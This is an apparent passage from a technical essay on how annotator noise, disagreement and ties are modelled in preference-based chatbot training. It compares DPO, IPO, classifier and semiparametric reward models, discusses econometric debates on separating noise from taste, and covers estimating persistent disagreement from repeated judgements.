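Log odds rise steeply as p approaches 100%. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. If everyone prefers A to B, the log odds are infinite, and the developer's penalty for moving away from the starting model no longer works, so the trained chatbot never writes B, however large β is.

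This does not require real unanimity. If 80% of people prefer A, three votes will all go to A about half the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets Ψ(p) = p. For a single pair of answers, DPO trains the model to raise its log odds of writing A rather than B by ln(p/(1 − p))/β, while IPO trains it to raise them by (2p − 1)/(2β).

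| Share choosing A | DPO's target at β = 1 | IPO's target at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

With one vote per pair, every pair is in the last row. IPO's target is then the same finite number for every pair, and the developer sets it by choosing β.

The paper also suggests why ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem. The best rewards for one-sided votes would be infinite, but in practice the reward model underfits, meaning its training stops short of the best fit, so the chatbot stays closer to its starting model. This supports the convenience reading, since RLHF works partly because developers don't fit its noise model fully. Yet Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues still attribute the randomness in votes to disagreement between people, because they define p as the share of people who prefer one answer. They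 reject only the logistic curve. IPO has not settled the matter in practice, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still describes DPO as prone to producing worse answers as training continues, and discusses several later remedies.

### A classifier in place of Bradley-Terry

If only ranking matters, a developer can drop the Bradley-Terry model altogether. Sun and colleagues aim for "order consistency", which means that an answer with a higher true reward should also get a higher learned score. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 are as good as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000 for choosing the best of three answers.

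One alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two training examples, one answer labelled "won" and the other "lost", and the classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single answer. The log odds of winning serve as the reward. Developers can use any standard classification method, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a network that scores both answers together.

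The classifier's target is an answer's win rate against whichever answers it was compared with, which leads back to the Borda count. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a perfect classifier would score options A, B and C at 0.41, 0.62 and −1.10, so it would rank B first, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Dropping the noise model therefore doesn't remove the problem that disagreement causes.

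Sun and colleagues tested the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs. They used three language models, each with and without extra fine-tuning, to write answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They used existing reward models in place of annotators, with logistic noise added. The noise scale ranged from 0.1 to 2, which made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. The number of labels ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. To test each learned reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 answers and checked the pick against the reward model that had supplied the labels.

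The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, even though the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The classifiers' advantage grew as labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A method that copes well with wrong labels apparently helped more than a correct model of the noise.

The classifiers also did better when the pairs were made more varied by comparing answers to different prompts. The improvement was largest when the two answers to a single prompt were much alike. A reward model can easily score both a poem and instructions for removing a pedal, but it isn't clear that a person could meaningfully compare the two.

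However, the results depend on the test. Picking the best of 500 answers uses only their order, so errors in the scale could not have counted against either method. Order consistency also assumes that people choose the better answer at least half the time, and more often when the gap is larger. The paper's theoretical guarantee further requires a model that agrees with more than 85% of votes, and no model can predict new votes that well unless annotators are right at least that often.

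### What a false model recovers

Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model has a definite target even when the model is wrong. With unlimited data and training, the fit finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the actual ones, as measured by the average KL divergence over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears.

The closest fit can still be poor. In the earlier cycle of three poems, 70% prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, then by symmetry the best fit gives all three poems the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is 20 percentage points off. More votes would make the developer more certain of this result but would not reduce the error.

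The researchers checked the theorem in a simulation with 16 items. They altered the true shares so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them, while leaving the best-fitting scores unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to their target as in the unaltered version. But the predicted shares were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 in the unaltered version, and a developer who checked only whether the scores had settled would have missed the difference.

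They also show that the model is exactly true when the odds that one answer beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, as in Bradley and Terry's original formula. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing answers independently of each other for each prompt. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers.

A developer can arrange this without any annotators. Suppose a strong chatbot supplies every "winning" answer and a weak one every "losing" answer. The strong chatbot writes answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the weak one writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. The probability that A beats B is then proportional to 0.6 × 0.8, and the probability that B beats A to 0.4 × 0.2, so the odds are 6 to 1 and A wins 86% of these comparisons. The scores are ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for A and ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69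 for B, and applying the logistic function to their difference of 1.79 also gives 86%.

The Bradley-Terry model fits these data perfectly, though nobody compared the two answers. Its noise comes from the strong chatbot sometimes writing B and the weak one sometimes writing A. A perfect fit therefore does not prove that the noise term describes people. Nor is it evidence that the term fails to describe people when the votes are human, since annotators who follow the model would also produce a perfect fit. The independence condition fails when, for example, a developer creates the winning answer by editing the losing one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may then be wrong.

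### Leaving the shape of the noise unknown

Econometricians have long estimated choice models without assuming a distribution for the error. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies this approach to chatbot training. He assumes the probability of choosing A is Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model is "semiparametric" because it keeps one structured part, the reward gap, and leaves the shape of Φ free.

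We can still learn a good deal about the rewards from votes. Suppose that 70% choose A over B and 70% choose B over C. If the curve always rises with the reward gap, the two gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. A logistic curve would predict that 84% choose A over C. If only 76% do, the noise is not logistic, but the gap is still twice as large, and we learn that the curve's height at that gap is 76%. With enough different answers, chains of comparisons like this determine all the rewards except for their overall scale and a constant for each prompt. With only two answers per prompt and no richer set of comparisons, there would be no such chains.

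Kallus does not need the scale, because he fixes how far the chatbot may move from its starting model and then chooses the KL coefficient that produces that distance. Doubling every reward would double the coefficient and leave the chatbot the same.

Kallus proposes three ways to train without knowing the curve. One finds the best rising curve for each candidate chatbot, another estimates the curve by regression, and a third avoids the curve by ranking pairs against other pairs. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, he replaced the logistic curve with an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. DPO did well when the shift was zero and steadily worse as it grew. The regression method did best throughout. A small experiment with a language model gave similar results, except that the ranking method was the steadiest. Kallus cautions that the results of this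 experiment are only qualitative. Both experiments used simulated votes, but they show that a wrong noise model can lead to a worse chatbot. This counts against the claim that nothing in training depends on the curve.

The method also has to assume that the same curve applies to every pair. The earlier mixture of annotators who like detail and annotators who like brevity violates this assumption, because a smaller share chose A over C than A over B although the reward gap was twice as large, and a rising curve would give the larger gap a larger share. If the noise can differ from pair to pair, and the answer with the higher reward is only guaranteed at least half the votes, then the votes generally show only which answer in each pair has the higher reward. Kallus notes that rewards with the same order can lead to different chatbots, though he still considers it valuable to get the order right.

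### Where order is not enough

Developers who pick the best of several answers need only know how the answers rank. RLHF, however, trains a chatbot to maximise its average reward, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

Suppose one chatbot's answers always have a reward of 2, while another's have a reward of 3 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The first chatbot has the higher average, 2 against 1.8. Now replace every reward r with e^r, which keeps all answers in the same order. The averages become 7.4 and 12.5, and training would favour the second chatbot. This change would matter to a developer who cares about avoiding bad answers.

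Gaps between scores matter again when a developer adds up several rewards or weighs one against a penalty, such as the KL term. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a Bradley-Terry reward often does not measure how good an image is, even when it predicts human choices accurately. It replaces each reward with an estimated win rate against the starting model's images, so that all the rewards have the same bounded range. The same score difference can also mean different things for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and found that the relationship between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt.

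### What a calibrated scale measures

The scale carries information if the model's predicted probabilities match new votes. A reward model is calibrated if the favoured answer wins about 70% of the time in pairs where its predicted chance of winning is 70%.

A model can rank most pairs correctly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model orders 74% of new pairs correctly and gives the two answers in every pair scores that differ by 10.8. Its average loss on those pairs is 2.8, four times the loss of a model that scores all answers the same. Dividing every score by ten reduces the loss to 0.57 without changing the order of any pair. The scale that minimises the loss on new votes therefore measures how well the scores predict those votes.

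Researchers often have to find this scale after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) grouped the predictions of existing reward models into ranges and replaced each prediction with the observed choice rate in its range. On two datasets, the new probabilities matched the remaining data better than the original ones. *WildReward* (2026) passed score differences through a logistic function with an adjustable slope and offset, fitted both on half of a benchmark, and reported an average calibration error below 3% on the other half. The slope corresponds to 1/s, and the researchers estimated it separately from the rewards.

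Such results don't always concern human choice rates. Benchmarks usually label one answer in each pair as better, so calibration on them concerns how often the model is wrong. This also applies to *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which found that well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate on a benchmark too, though some did well on one measure and less well on the other. *CHARM* (2025) comes closer to human choices by comparing the win rates that reward models give to whole chatbots with the rates implied by Chatbot Arena votes. It found that the reward models overvalued some chatbots, and that adjusting the scores reduced this bias, including for two chatbots not used in the adjustment. However, a correct win rate for a chatbot can hide errors on individual pairs that cancel out.

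Calibration on single human votes also leaves the source of a reward model's uncertainty ambiguous. Suppose that a model gives the favoured answer a 70% chance in each of 1,000 pairs, and 700 of the votes agree with it. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the result could arise in two ways. In every pair, 70% of annotators might choose the favoured answer. Alternatively, all annotators might choose it in 700 of the pairs and reject it in the other 300, and the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of pair. In the second case annotators neither disagree nor make random errors, so all the uncertainty comes from the model.

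Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this happens in practice. Their Bradley-Terry model trained on all MultiPref votes was about as confident when annotators split as when they agreed. A calibrated model could give both kinds of pair the same probability if it can't tell them apart. A better network would predict larger score gaps for agreed pairs and smaller ones for split pairs, even though the annotators and their votes hadn't changed.

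## What choice data can and cannot separate

If the same votes fit every reading of the noise, separating the readings requires data on which they make different predictions. Econometricians have long argued about one version of this problem, whether choices can show that one person is noisier than another or only that the two have different tastes. A 2026 theorem deals with another version, whether annotators disagree with each other or with themselves.

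### Noisier, or just less interested

Suppose Anna and Bea each judge many pairs of answers that differ in accuracy and brevity. An analyst fits a separate logistic model to each person's choices, with the noise scale set to 1. Anna's weights are 4 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, and Bea's are 2 and 1. Bea may care half as much as Anna about both features, or she may have the same tastes as Anna but twice the noise scale.

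The algebra is short. Write w for an annotator's weights, s for her noise scale and x for the differences between A and B in each feature. The reward gap w · x is the sum of each weight times its difference, so

P(A over B) = σ((w · x) / s) = σ(θ · x), where θ = w / s.

Only the ratio θ affects an annotator's choices, just as with a single noise scale for everyone. Unlimited choices from every annotator would therefore show how θ varies between people, but not how much of that variation comes from w and how much from s. The sum-to-one rule in *The Missing Coefficients* fixes this split by convention. Under that rule, Anna and Bea have identical tastes, and Bea is twice as noisy.

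Choices reveal the ratios between a person's weights. Anna and Bea, for example, both value accuracy twice as much as brevity. A third annotator with weights of 2 for accuracy and −1 for brevity prefers long answers. A different noise scale can't explain how she differs from Anna and Bea, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere used the ratios to compare noise between datasets, assuming that people in both have the same tastes. Suppose a model fitted to experts' votes gives weights of 3 and 1, and one fitted to crowd workers' votes gives 1.5 and 0.5. The second set of weights is the first multiplied by 0.5, so under the assumption the crowd workers are twice as noisy. If their weights were 1.5 and 1 instead, no common factor would relate the two sets, and the analyst would have to give up the assumption. A common factor doesn't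 prove the assumption, though, since crowd workers who cared half as much about everything would also produce one.

### The dispute over personal noise scales

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to go further and estimate how noise differs between individuals. Economists already had the mixed logit, a logistic model in which the weights vary from person to person, usually with a normal distribution. Fiebig and colleagues added a personal scale. In the simplest version of their model,

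θ = c · (average weights + personal deviations),

where c is the inverse of the person's noise scale and has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. They fitted the model to ten choice experiments about medical procedures, mobile phones, food delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two of their three criteria for comparing models, a model with personal scales beat the normal mixed logit in all ten. In three of them the winner was a model in which people differ only in scale. Personal scales seemed to matter most for medical decisions and mobile phones, and Fiebig and colleagues suggested, tentatively, that complicated choices make people differ more in how randomly they choose.

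In their introduction, they acknowledge that differences in scale alone are observationally equivalent to proportional changes in all of a person's weights. Their model can still produce an estimate because it assumes that the deviations are normal and the scale is lognormal. So if θ has a long tail in the data, the fit attributes the tail to scale.

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, reply that such models only describe the distribution of θ in a different way. When they fit better, it may be because a lognormal times a normal is a more flexible shape than a normal. To show this, Hess and Rose used 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to all the observed choices. Values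 closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Distribution of the weights | Personal noise scale | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | No | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Lognormal, independent | Yes | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Lognormal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,323.9 |

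With normal weights, adding a personal scale improves the fit by 307 points, but this isn't strong evidence that people differ in noise. The product of two lognormals is also lognormal, so the fourth and fifth models are the same model written in two ways. In the fourth, people differ greatly in noise, and a person one standard deviation above the median has a scale factor 6.4 times the median. The fifth has no personal noise scale, only a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of the weights on time and cost. The two fit equally well, apart from small simulation errors. In the sixth model, the personal scale is redundant, and its estimated spread could easily be zero.

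Reading too much into a good fit can lead to practical errors. When Hess and Rose let people differ only in scale, their model fit 1,121 points better than one in which everyone was alike. But the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from 38 kroner to 9, apparently because the model forced everyone to value time and money in the same proportion.

Their argument doesn't depend on the Danish data, since the algebra applies to any model whose utility is a weighted sum of features. They also don't deny that some people choose more erratically than others. Fiebig and colleagues' result on ten datasets is still evidence that a normal distribution describes people's weights poorly, which is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show why the fit is poor.

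Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain the same point through correlations. Households that respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance often respond strongly to a cheap loan too, so the two weights correlate positively. Other households want rebates because they dislike borrowing, which lowers the correlation. Differences in noise raise it, because a noisier household has smaller values of θ for every feature. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, no analysis of the choices can divide it among these causes. An unrestricted mixed logit with ten features has 45 such correlations. The usual form of Fiebig and colleagues' model represents them all with one parameter, which therefore absorbs whatever correlation exists.

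### Ways to separate noise from taste

Hess and Train allow one weak conclusion from testing the restricted model against an unrestricted one with otherwise identical distributions. If the test doesn't reject the restriction, the correlations are consistent with scale being their only source, though there may also be too little data to detect another.

The criticism concerns random differences in scale, and Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the scale to something measured, such as answer length or the hour of the shift. If the same annotators' fitted weights all shrink by a third between the first hour and the fifth, a rise in noise is a natural explanation, but it assumes that their tastes haven't changed. Tired annotators might start to prefer short answers, and then the weights would not all shrink in proportion. Hess and Train add that when the scale still has a random part, its estimated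 link to age or education can reflect differences in taste associated with those traits.

Another way is to measure attention separately. Hess and Rose cite a model by Hess and Stathopoulos that uses each respondent's scale to explain both her choices and a separate measure of her engagement with the survey. They also mention that w and s can be separated when utility is not a simple weighted sum, though researchers rarely use such models.

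An experiment would be more direct. If Bea has Anna's tastes but skims, paying her to slow down should bring her choices closer to Anna's. If she just cares less about both features, extra time should change little. The two accounts predict the same choices under present conditions but different ones once she slows down, which is also why a developer should care which is true.

A successful estimate of s would not show that the noise is error. Hess and Train define differences in scale as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the model, relative to those inside it. If a model includes only accuracy and brevity, an annotator who cares a great deal about humour will appear noisy.

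### Three worlds behind an even split

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study what votes on a single pair can reveal, without using features, rewards or the logistic curve. In their model, each annotator has a lasting type, which may consist of her values, habits or way of reading the task. Each time she judges the pair, she answers A, B or "neither", with probabilities that depend on her type. "Neither" covers ties, indecision, refusals and cases where she considers A and B incomparable. Let m be her probability of answering A minus her probability of answering B, so m is 1 for someone who always answers A and −1 for someone who always answers B. Three numbers then describe the population.

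| Symbol | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Aggregate preference | The average of m over all annotators |
| τ | Persistent disagreement | The variance of m between annotators |
| α | Non-binary mass | The average probability of answering "neither" |

A forced choice hides the third answer. The paper assumes that an annotator whose answer is "neither" tosses a fair coin, so the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. The 70 to 30 split on the goldfish poems therefore gives μ = 0.4. It says very little about τ and α, which can take any values that satisfy

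0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both upper limits follow because, for an annotator who answers "neither" with probability a, the absolute value of m is at most 1 − a. Averaging over annotators gives the limit on α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most the absolute value of m, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. The variance τ is that average minus μ², which gives the limit on τ.

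Every combination of α and τ inside the limits can occur. τ is 0 when all annotators are identical and largest when they form three groups that always answer A, always answer B or always answer "neither". Mixing these two kinds of population gives the values in between. For the poems, α can be anything up to 0.6. At α = 0.2, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.64. At τ = 0.64, 60% of annotators always prefer A, 20% always prefer B and 20% have no preference. That last 20% choose by coin toss, which brings A's share to 70%.

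The ambiguity is easiest to see when the votes split evenly. Saravanan and colleagues describe three populations that all produce this split.

| Population | τ | α | Asked twice, an annotator contradicts herself | Allowed to answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | Half the time | Nobody does |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 1 | 0 | Never | Nobody does |
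| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | Half the time | Everyone does |

A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the chatbot in the second and ask a better question in the third. Anonymous votes can't help the developer choose between these, however many there are, because any test that uses only the votes gives each result equally often in all three populations. A test that correctly detects two firm camps 90% of the time will also wrongly detect them 90% of the time when everyone is wavering.

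As the fourth and fifth columns show, repeated questions identify the firm camps, and a "neither" button identifies the people without a preference. Each leaves the other two populations indistinguishable, so a developer needs both to tell all three apart.

### Asking the same annotator twice

We can measure τ from repeats using the following identity. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the product of two votes is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the probability that they differ is one half of (1 − the average product).

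If the votes come from two different annotators, they are independent, and the average product is μ². If one annotator votes twice and her second vote does not depend on her first, the average product for her is m². Averaged over all annotators this becomes μ² + τ, because τ is the variance of m. Therefore

disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement within annotators = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

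and the first minus the second is τ/2.

When annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, two annotators chosen at random disagree 42% of the time. What the noise term τ represents depends on how often a single annotator contradicts herself when she judges the same pair again.

| An annotator contradicts herself | τ | A population that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 42% of the time | 0 | Everyone chooses A 70% of the time |
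| 20% of the time | 0.44 | 76% lean towards A and 24% towards B, and each chooses her favourite 89% of the time |
| Never | 0.84 | 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B |

The top row is Thurstone's single judge, whose preferences vary, and the bottom row is McFadden's population of judges with stable preferences. The identity can also be used to distinguish the earlier mixture of annotators who like detail and annotators who like brevity from the single group with five times the noise that it looked like. Annotators in a group that noisy would contradict themselves 49% of the time, but those in the mixture do so only 12% of the time, which gives a τ of 0.74.

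τ can be positive even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose everyone prefers A by a reward gap of 4, but half the annotators are careful, with a noise scale of 1, and half are careless, with a noise scale of 10. The careful half choose A 98% of the time and the careless half 60%. On average, two different annotators disagree 33% of the time, a single annotator contradicts herself 26% of the time, and τ is 0.15. All of this "persistent disagreement" comes from a lasting difference in how careful the annotators are. This is the econometric problem again, because m depends on θ and therefore mixes taste with noise.

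A large enough τ shows that some annotators lean towards B. If every annotator chose A at least half the time, m would lie between 0 and 1, m² would never exceed m, and τ could be at most μ − μ². For a 70 to 30 split, that limit is 0.24, which corresponds to annotators contradicting themselves 30% of the time. If they contradict themselves less often than that, some of them must lean towards B, provided that the assumptions of the identity hold. They may lean that way because they misread the task, since Saravanan and colleagues state that τ covers stable misunderstandings as well as values.

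The estimate needs a fair amount of data. If 100 annotators judge a pair twice and 20% contradict themselves, that rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which alone gives τ a standard error of 0.08. Saravanan and colleagues also prove how many judgements are sufficient to sort pairs by whether τ and α lie above chosen thresholds. For one pair whose τ and α are each 0.1 from the threshold, with a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about 61,000 single votes, 15,000 repeated ones and 960 with a "neither" button. These are cautious upper bounds, but no developer collects close to that many judgements for a single pair.

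Estimating average persistent disagreement across many pairs takes far fewer votes per pair than estimating it for each pair separately. Since the identity holds for each pair, it also holds for the average. A developer could collect votes on 5,000 pairs from two annotators, ask one of them to vote on each pair again, and compare how often the two annotators disagree with how often the one asked twice changes their vote. This would show how much persistent disagreement the dataset contains on average, but not which pairs it comes from.

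Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data that followed their assumptions. They generated three kinds of pairs, with high τ, high α or neither, and gave all three the same spread of vote shares. A rule using only the votes was close to chance at telling the kinds apart. Adding repeats let a rule identify the pairs that divided people, and adding a "neither" button let it identify the pairs on which many had no preference. Only the rule that used both recognised all three kinds reliably.

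### When the second answer misleads

The derivation assumes that an annotator's two votes are independent once her type is given, but memory breaks this assumption. Suppose every annotator has a 70% chance of choosing poem A, so τ is 0. If half of them remember their first vote and repeat it to seem consistent, the rate of self-contradiction drops from 42% to 21%. The identity then gives a τ of 0.42, and a developer might personalise a chatbot for differences that don't exist. A longer wait between the questions reduces this risk, and hiding the repeats among other pairs should help too.

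Waiting too long brings the opposite problem, since people may change their minds. Suppose that five of the 70 firm supporters of poem A and five of the 30 firm supporters of poem B change sides over a month. The split is still 70 to 30, but 10% of annotators now contradict their earlier votes, so τ comes out at 0.64 instead of 0.84. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the estimate is for. The lost 0.20 comes from sincere changes of mind, which are neither lasting disagreement nor carelessness.

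Clicking habits also persist when annotators answer the same question twice. Suppose no annotator prefers either poem and poem A is always on the left. 20% of annotators always click left, 20% always click right, and the rest choose either side with equal probability. Different annotators then disagree half the time, an annotator contradicts herself only 30% of the time, and τ is 0.4. If the developer swaps the two poems for the second question, the habitual clickers always contradict themselves, the rate rises to 70%, and the identity gives −0.4. A variance can't be negative, so this result reveals the habit. If annotators also have real preferences, the two effects partly cancel when the poems are swapped, and a small positive τ is hard to interpret.

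Habits matter even more for people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues replace the fair coin with one that favours A with probability λ, and show that the average vote becomes μ + (2λ − 1) · α, so even μ can no longer be recovered from the votes. In an extreme case, 30% of annotators prefer poem B and the other 70% have no preference but click on the left, where poem A is. Poem A then wins 70 to 30, although nobody prefers it. If each poem appeared on the left equally often, B would win 65 to 35.

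Finally, the annotators who answer twice have to be typical of those who answer once. If only the most committed come back for a second session, their consistency is weak evidence of how consistent the others are.

### Knowing that people differ without knowing how

Asking annotators the same question twice measures how much they differ, but it doesn't identify what types of annotator there are. The middle row of the earlier table, with a τ of 0.44, also fits a different population, in which half the annotators always choose poem A, a tenth always choose poem B and the remaining 40% toss a coin. In both populations, 70% of votes go to A and annotators contradict themselves 20% of the time. Four votes from each annotator would begin to distinguish the two populations. In the one where everyone leans one way, 62% of annotators would give the same answer all four times, compared with 65% in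 the one with coin tossers.

Once there are more than two options, the missing information can change which one a developer should choose. Suppose a publisher must send everyone the same one of three poems. Half the readers rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Votes on every pair split evenly, and every reader is consistent. If instead half rank them A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, both of these facts still hold. But poem B is a compromise that nobody ranks last in the first population, while half the readers rank it last in the second. Neither anonymous votes nor repeated votes on the same pair can distinguish the two populations.

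Linking each reader's votes on different pairs can distinguish the two populations. A reader who chooses A over B also chooses B over C in the first population, but C over B in the second. The econometricians can therefore learn more about tastes from their data, which include up to eight choices from each Danish traveller, than they could from the same number of anonymous votes.

Real annotators are noisy as well as different, which makes the types harder to recover. Saravanan and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that choices between two options are not enough to identify the types in a population with several types of preference, while richer answers such as rankings can be. A ranking of three poems helps because it links three judgements that one person made under the same tastes.

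A developer could use the two results in sequence. Repeated comparisons on a small sample would show whether annotators differ in a lasting way. If they do, rankings could show what the groups are. If τ is close to zero, there is no reason to pay for the rankings.

### Noise that differs by prompt

Annotators may also be noisier on some prompts than on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give every prompt y its own noise scale s(y):

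P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s(y)).

The model now has a separate noise scale for each prompt instead of a single one, and choices can't determine any of them. Earlier, informed annotators chose the correct pedal answer 88% of the time and poem A 70% of the time. If both prompts have a noise scale of 1, the reward gap is 2 for the pedal answers and 0.85 for the poems. But if the pedal question is clear enough to have a noise scale of 0.425, its gap is also 0.85. We can't tell from the votes whether annotators think the pedal advice matters more or just find it easier to judge.

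Khorasani and colleagues ask whether it would help if annotators also reported how strongly they prefer an answer. The developer turns each report into a margin, a lead that the chosen answer should have, in the same units as the reward. The model's score for a comparison is then

(reward gap − margin) / s(y).

They prove that these scores determine the noise scale s(y) only if the margins could not themselves be differences between rewards. For example, suppose that among three answers to one prompt, A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by a margin of 1. Adding the scores for those two comparisons and subtracting the score for A against C cancels the reward gaps. If the margin for A against C is 2, the margins cancel too, and the result is 0 whatever s(y) is. If that margin is 1, the result is −1/s(y), so a value of −0.5 would mean that s(y) is 2.

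The theorem has limited practical use, as the paper acknowledges. It assumes the scores are known, but a developer has only votes and reports of preference strength. Most prompts in the paper's training data also have only one pair of answers, and one comparison cannot determine the scale. The paper therefore uses comparisons from all prompts to train a small network that predicts a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt.

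According to Khorasani and colleagues, the scales that the network learns may reflect uncertain annotators, hard tasks or unclear instructions, but also errors made by the auxiliary chatbots that their method uses to estimate the reward gaps. They also show that differences in how much answer lengths vary can produce different fitted scales on their own, so the scales need not reflect annotation noise. One version of their method won 68% and 65% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on two sets of test prompts, as judged by a reward model. Because that version also used the margins and corrected for length, its success is weak evidence about the scales. A scale can also improve a chatbot without measuring how noisy the annotators were.

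Asking annotators to repeat a comparison would remove only part of the ambiguity. When votes on a prompt are split, repeats can show whether individual annotators waver or consistently disagree with one another. They can't show whether an annotator wavers because she values the two answers almost equally or because she finds them hard to compare. To tell these apart, a developer needs data besides her choices, such as how long she took to choose.

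## What repeated judgements, ties and response times show

To calculate persistent disagreement, a researcher needs to know how often two annotators disagree about a pair and how often one annotator contradicts herself on it. Datasets with several people's votes on each pair supply only the first number. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) complain in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks of generated text contain no data on how well human judges agree with themselves. One small retest of preferences came later.

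### Seventy-five comparisons judged twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is about chatbots that remember their users. In the final dataset, 87 people compared answers to their own questions to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories and the other did not. They chose from five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

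| First judgement | Same side after three days | Chance of picking the favourite that would produce this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

The last column assumes that every pair in a row has the same chance p, that the two judgements are independent, and that anyone who didn't repeat their choice reversed it. The two judgements then match with probability p² + (1 − p)².

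The overall rate of 68% is below the 75–85% that Chen and Liu cite for risky choices. People reversed their choice more often when their first preference was slight, which fits additive errors better than a fixed flip rate. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance, especially with only ten people.

The 24 mismatches also include an unknown number of ties, because people could answer "about the same" the second time. If all 24 were reversals, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time. If all were ties, and people forced to choose would have picked at random, the figure would be 16%. The researchers don't mention whether the two answers being compared swapped sides in the retest, so a habit of clicking on one side could also have affected the result.

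The persistent part cannot be computed from this study. Each participant judged answers to her own questions, written with her own memories, so no one else judged the same pair and disagreement between participants could not be measured.

The researchers also use the retest as a benchmark for their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, close to the 73.9% that people repeated. However, a model can predict people's choices more often than people repeat them. If a person picks her favourite 85% of the time, a model that always predicts the favourite is right 85% of the time, while two of her own answers match only 74% of the time because both contain noise. If people instead had completely firm preferences on 48% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, the limit on a model's accuracy would be 74%. Leaving ties aside, the retest rate is compatible with any limit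 from 74% to 85%.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines judgements of similarity rather than preference. Eight annotators judged 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three annotators for each pair. They rated overall similarity in the first round, then similarity of meaning and of form separately in the second, so the second round was not a retest of the first. Overall ratings depended mostly on meaning (a rank correlation of 0.71 with form held constant), but also on form (0.33 with meaning held constant). "Which answer is better?" also combines several questions, so an annotator who pays more attention to content on Monday and to layout on Thursday may contradict herself without making a mistake on either day.

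### When people may call it a tie

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants called 148 of 821 pairs (18%) "about the same". The researchers had used a language model to choose 15 pairs from each person's 100 candidates, selecting those with the most substantial differences, so ties would probably be more common in an unscreened set. Under the ordinary instructions for using memories, the share of ties ranged from 9.8% for answers by Gemini-3.1-Pro to 21.1% for answers by GPT-5.2.

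If annotators had been forced to choose, they would have had to pick a winner in these tied pairs too. If they pick at random whenever they see no difference, ties on 18% of pairs add nine percentage points to the rate at which they contradict themselves, even though none of these added contradictions comes from a misjudgement.

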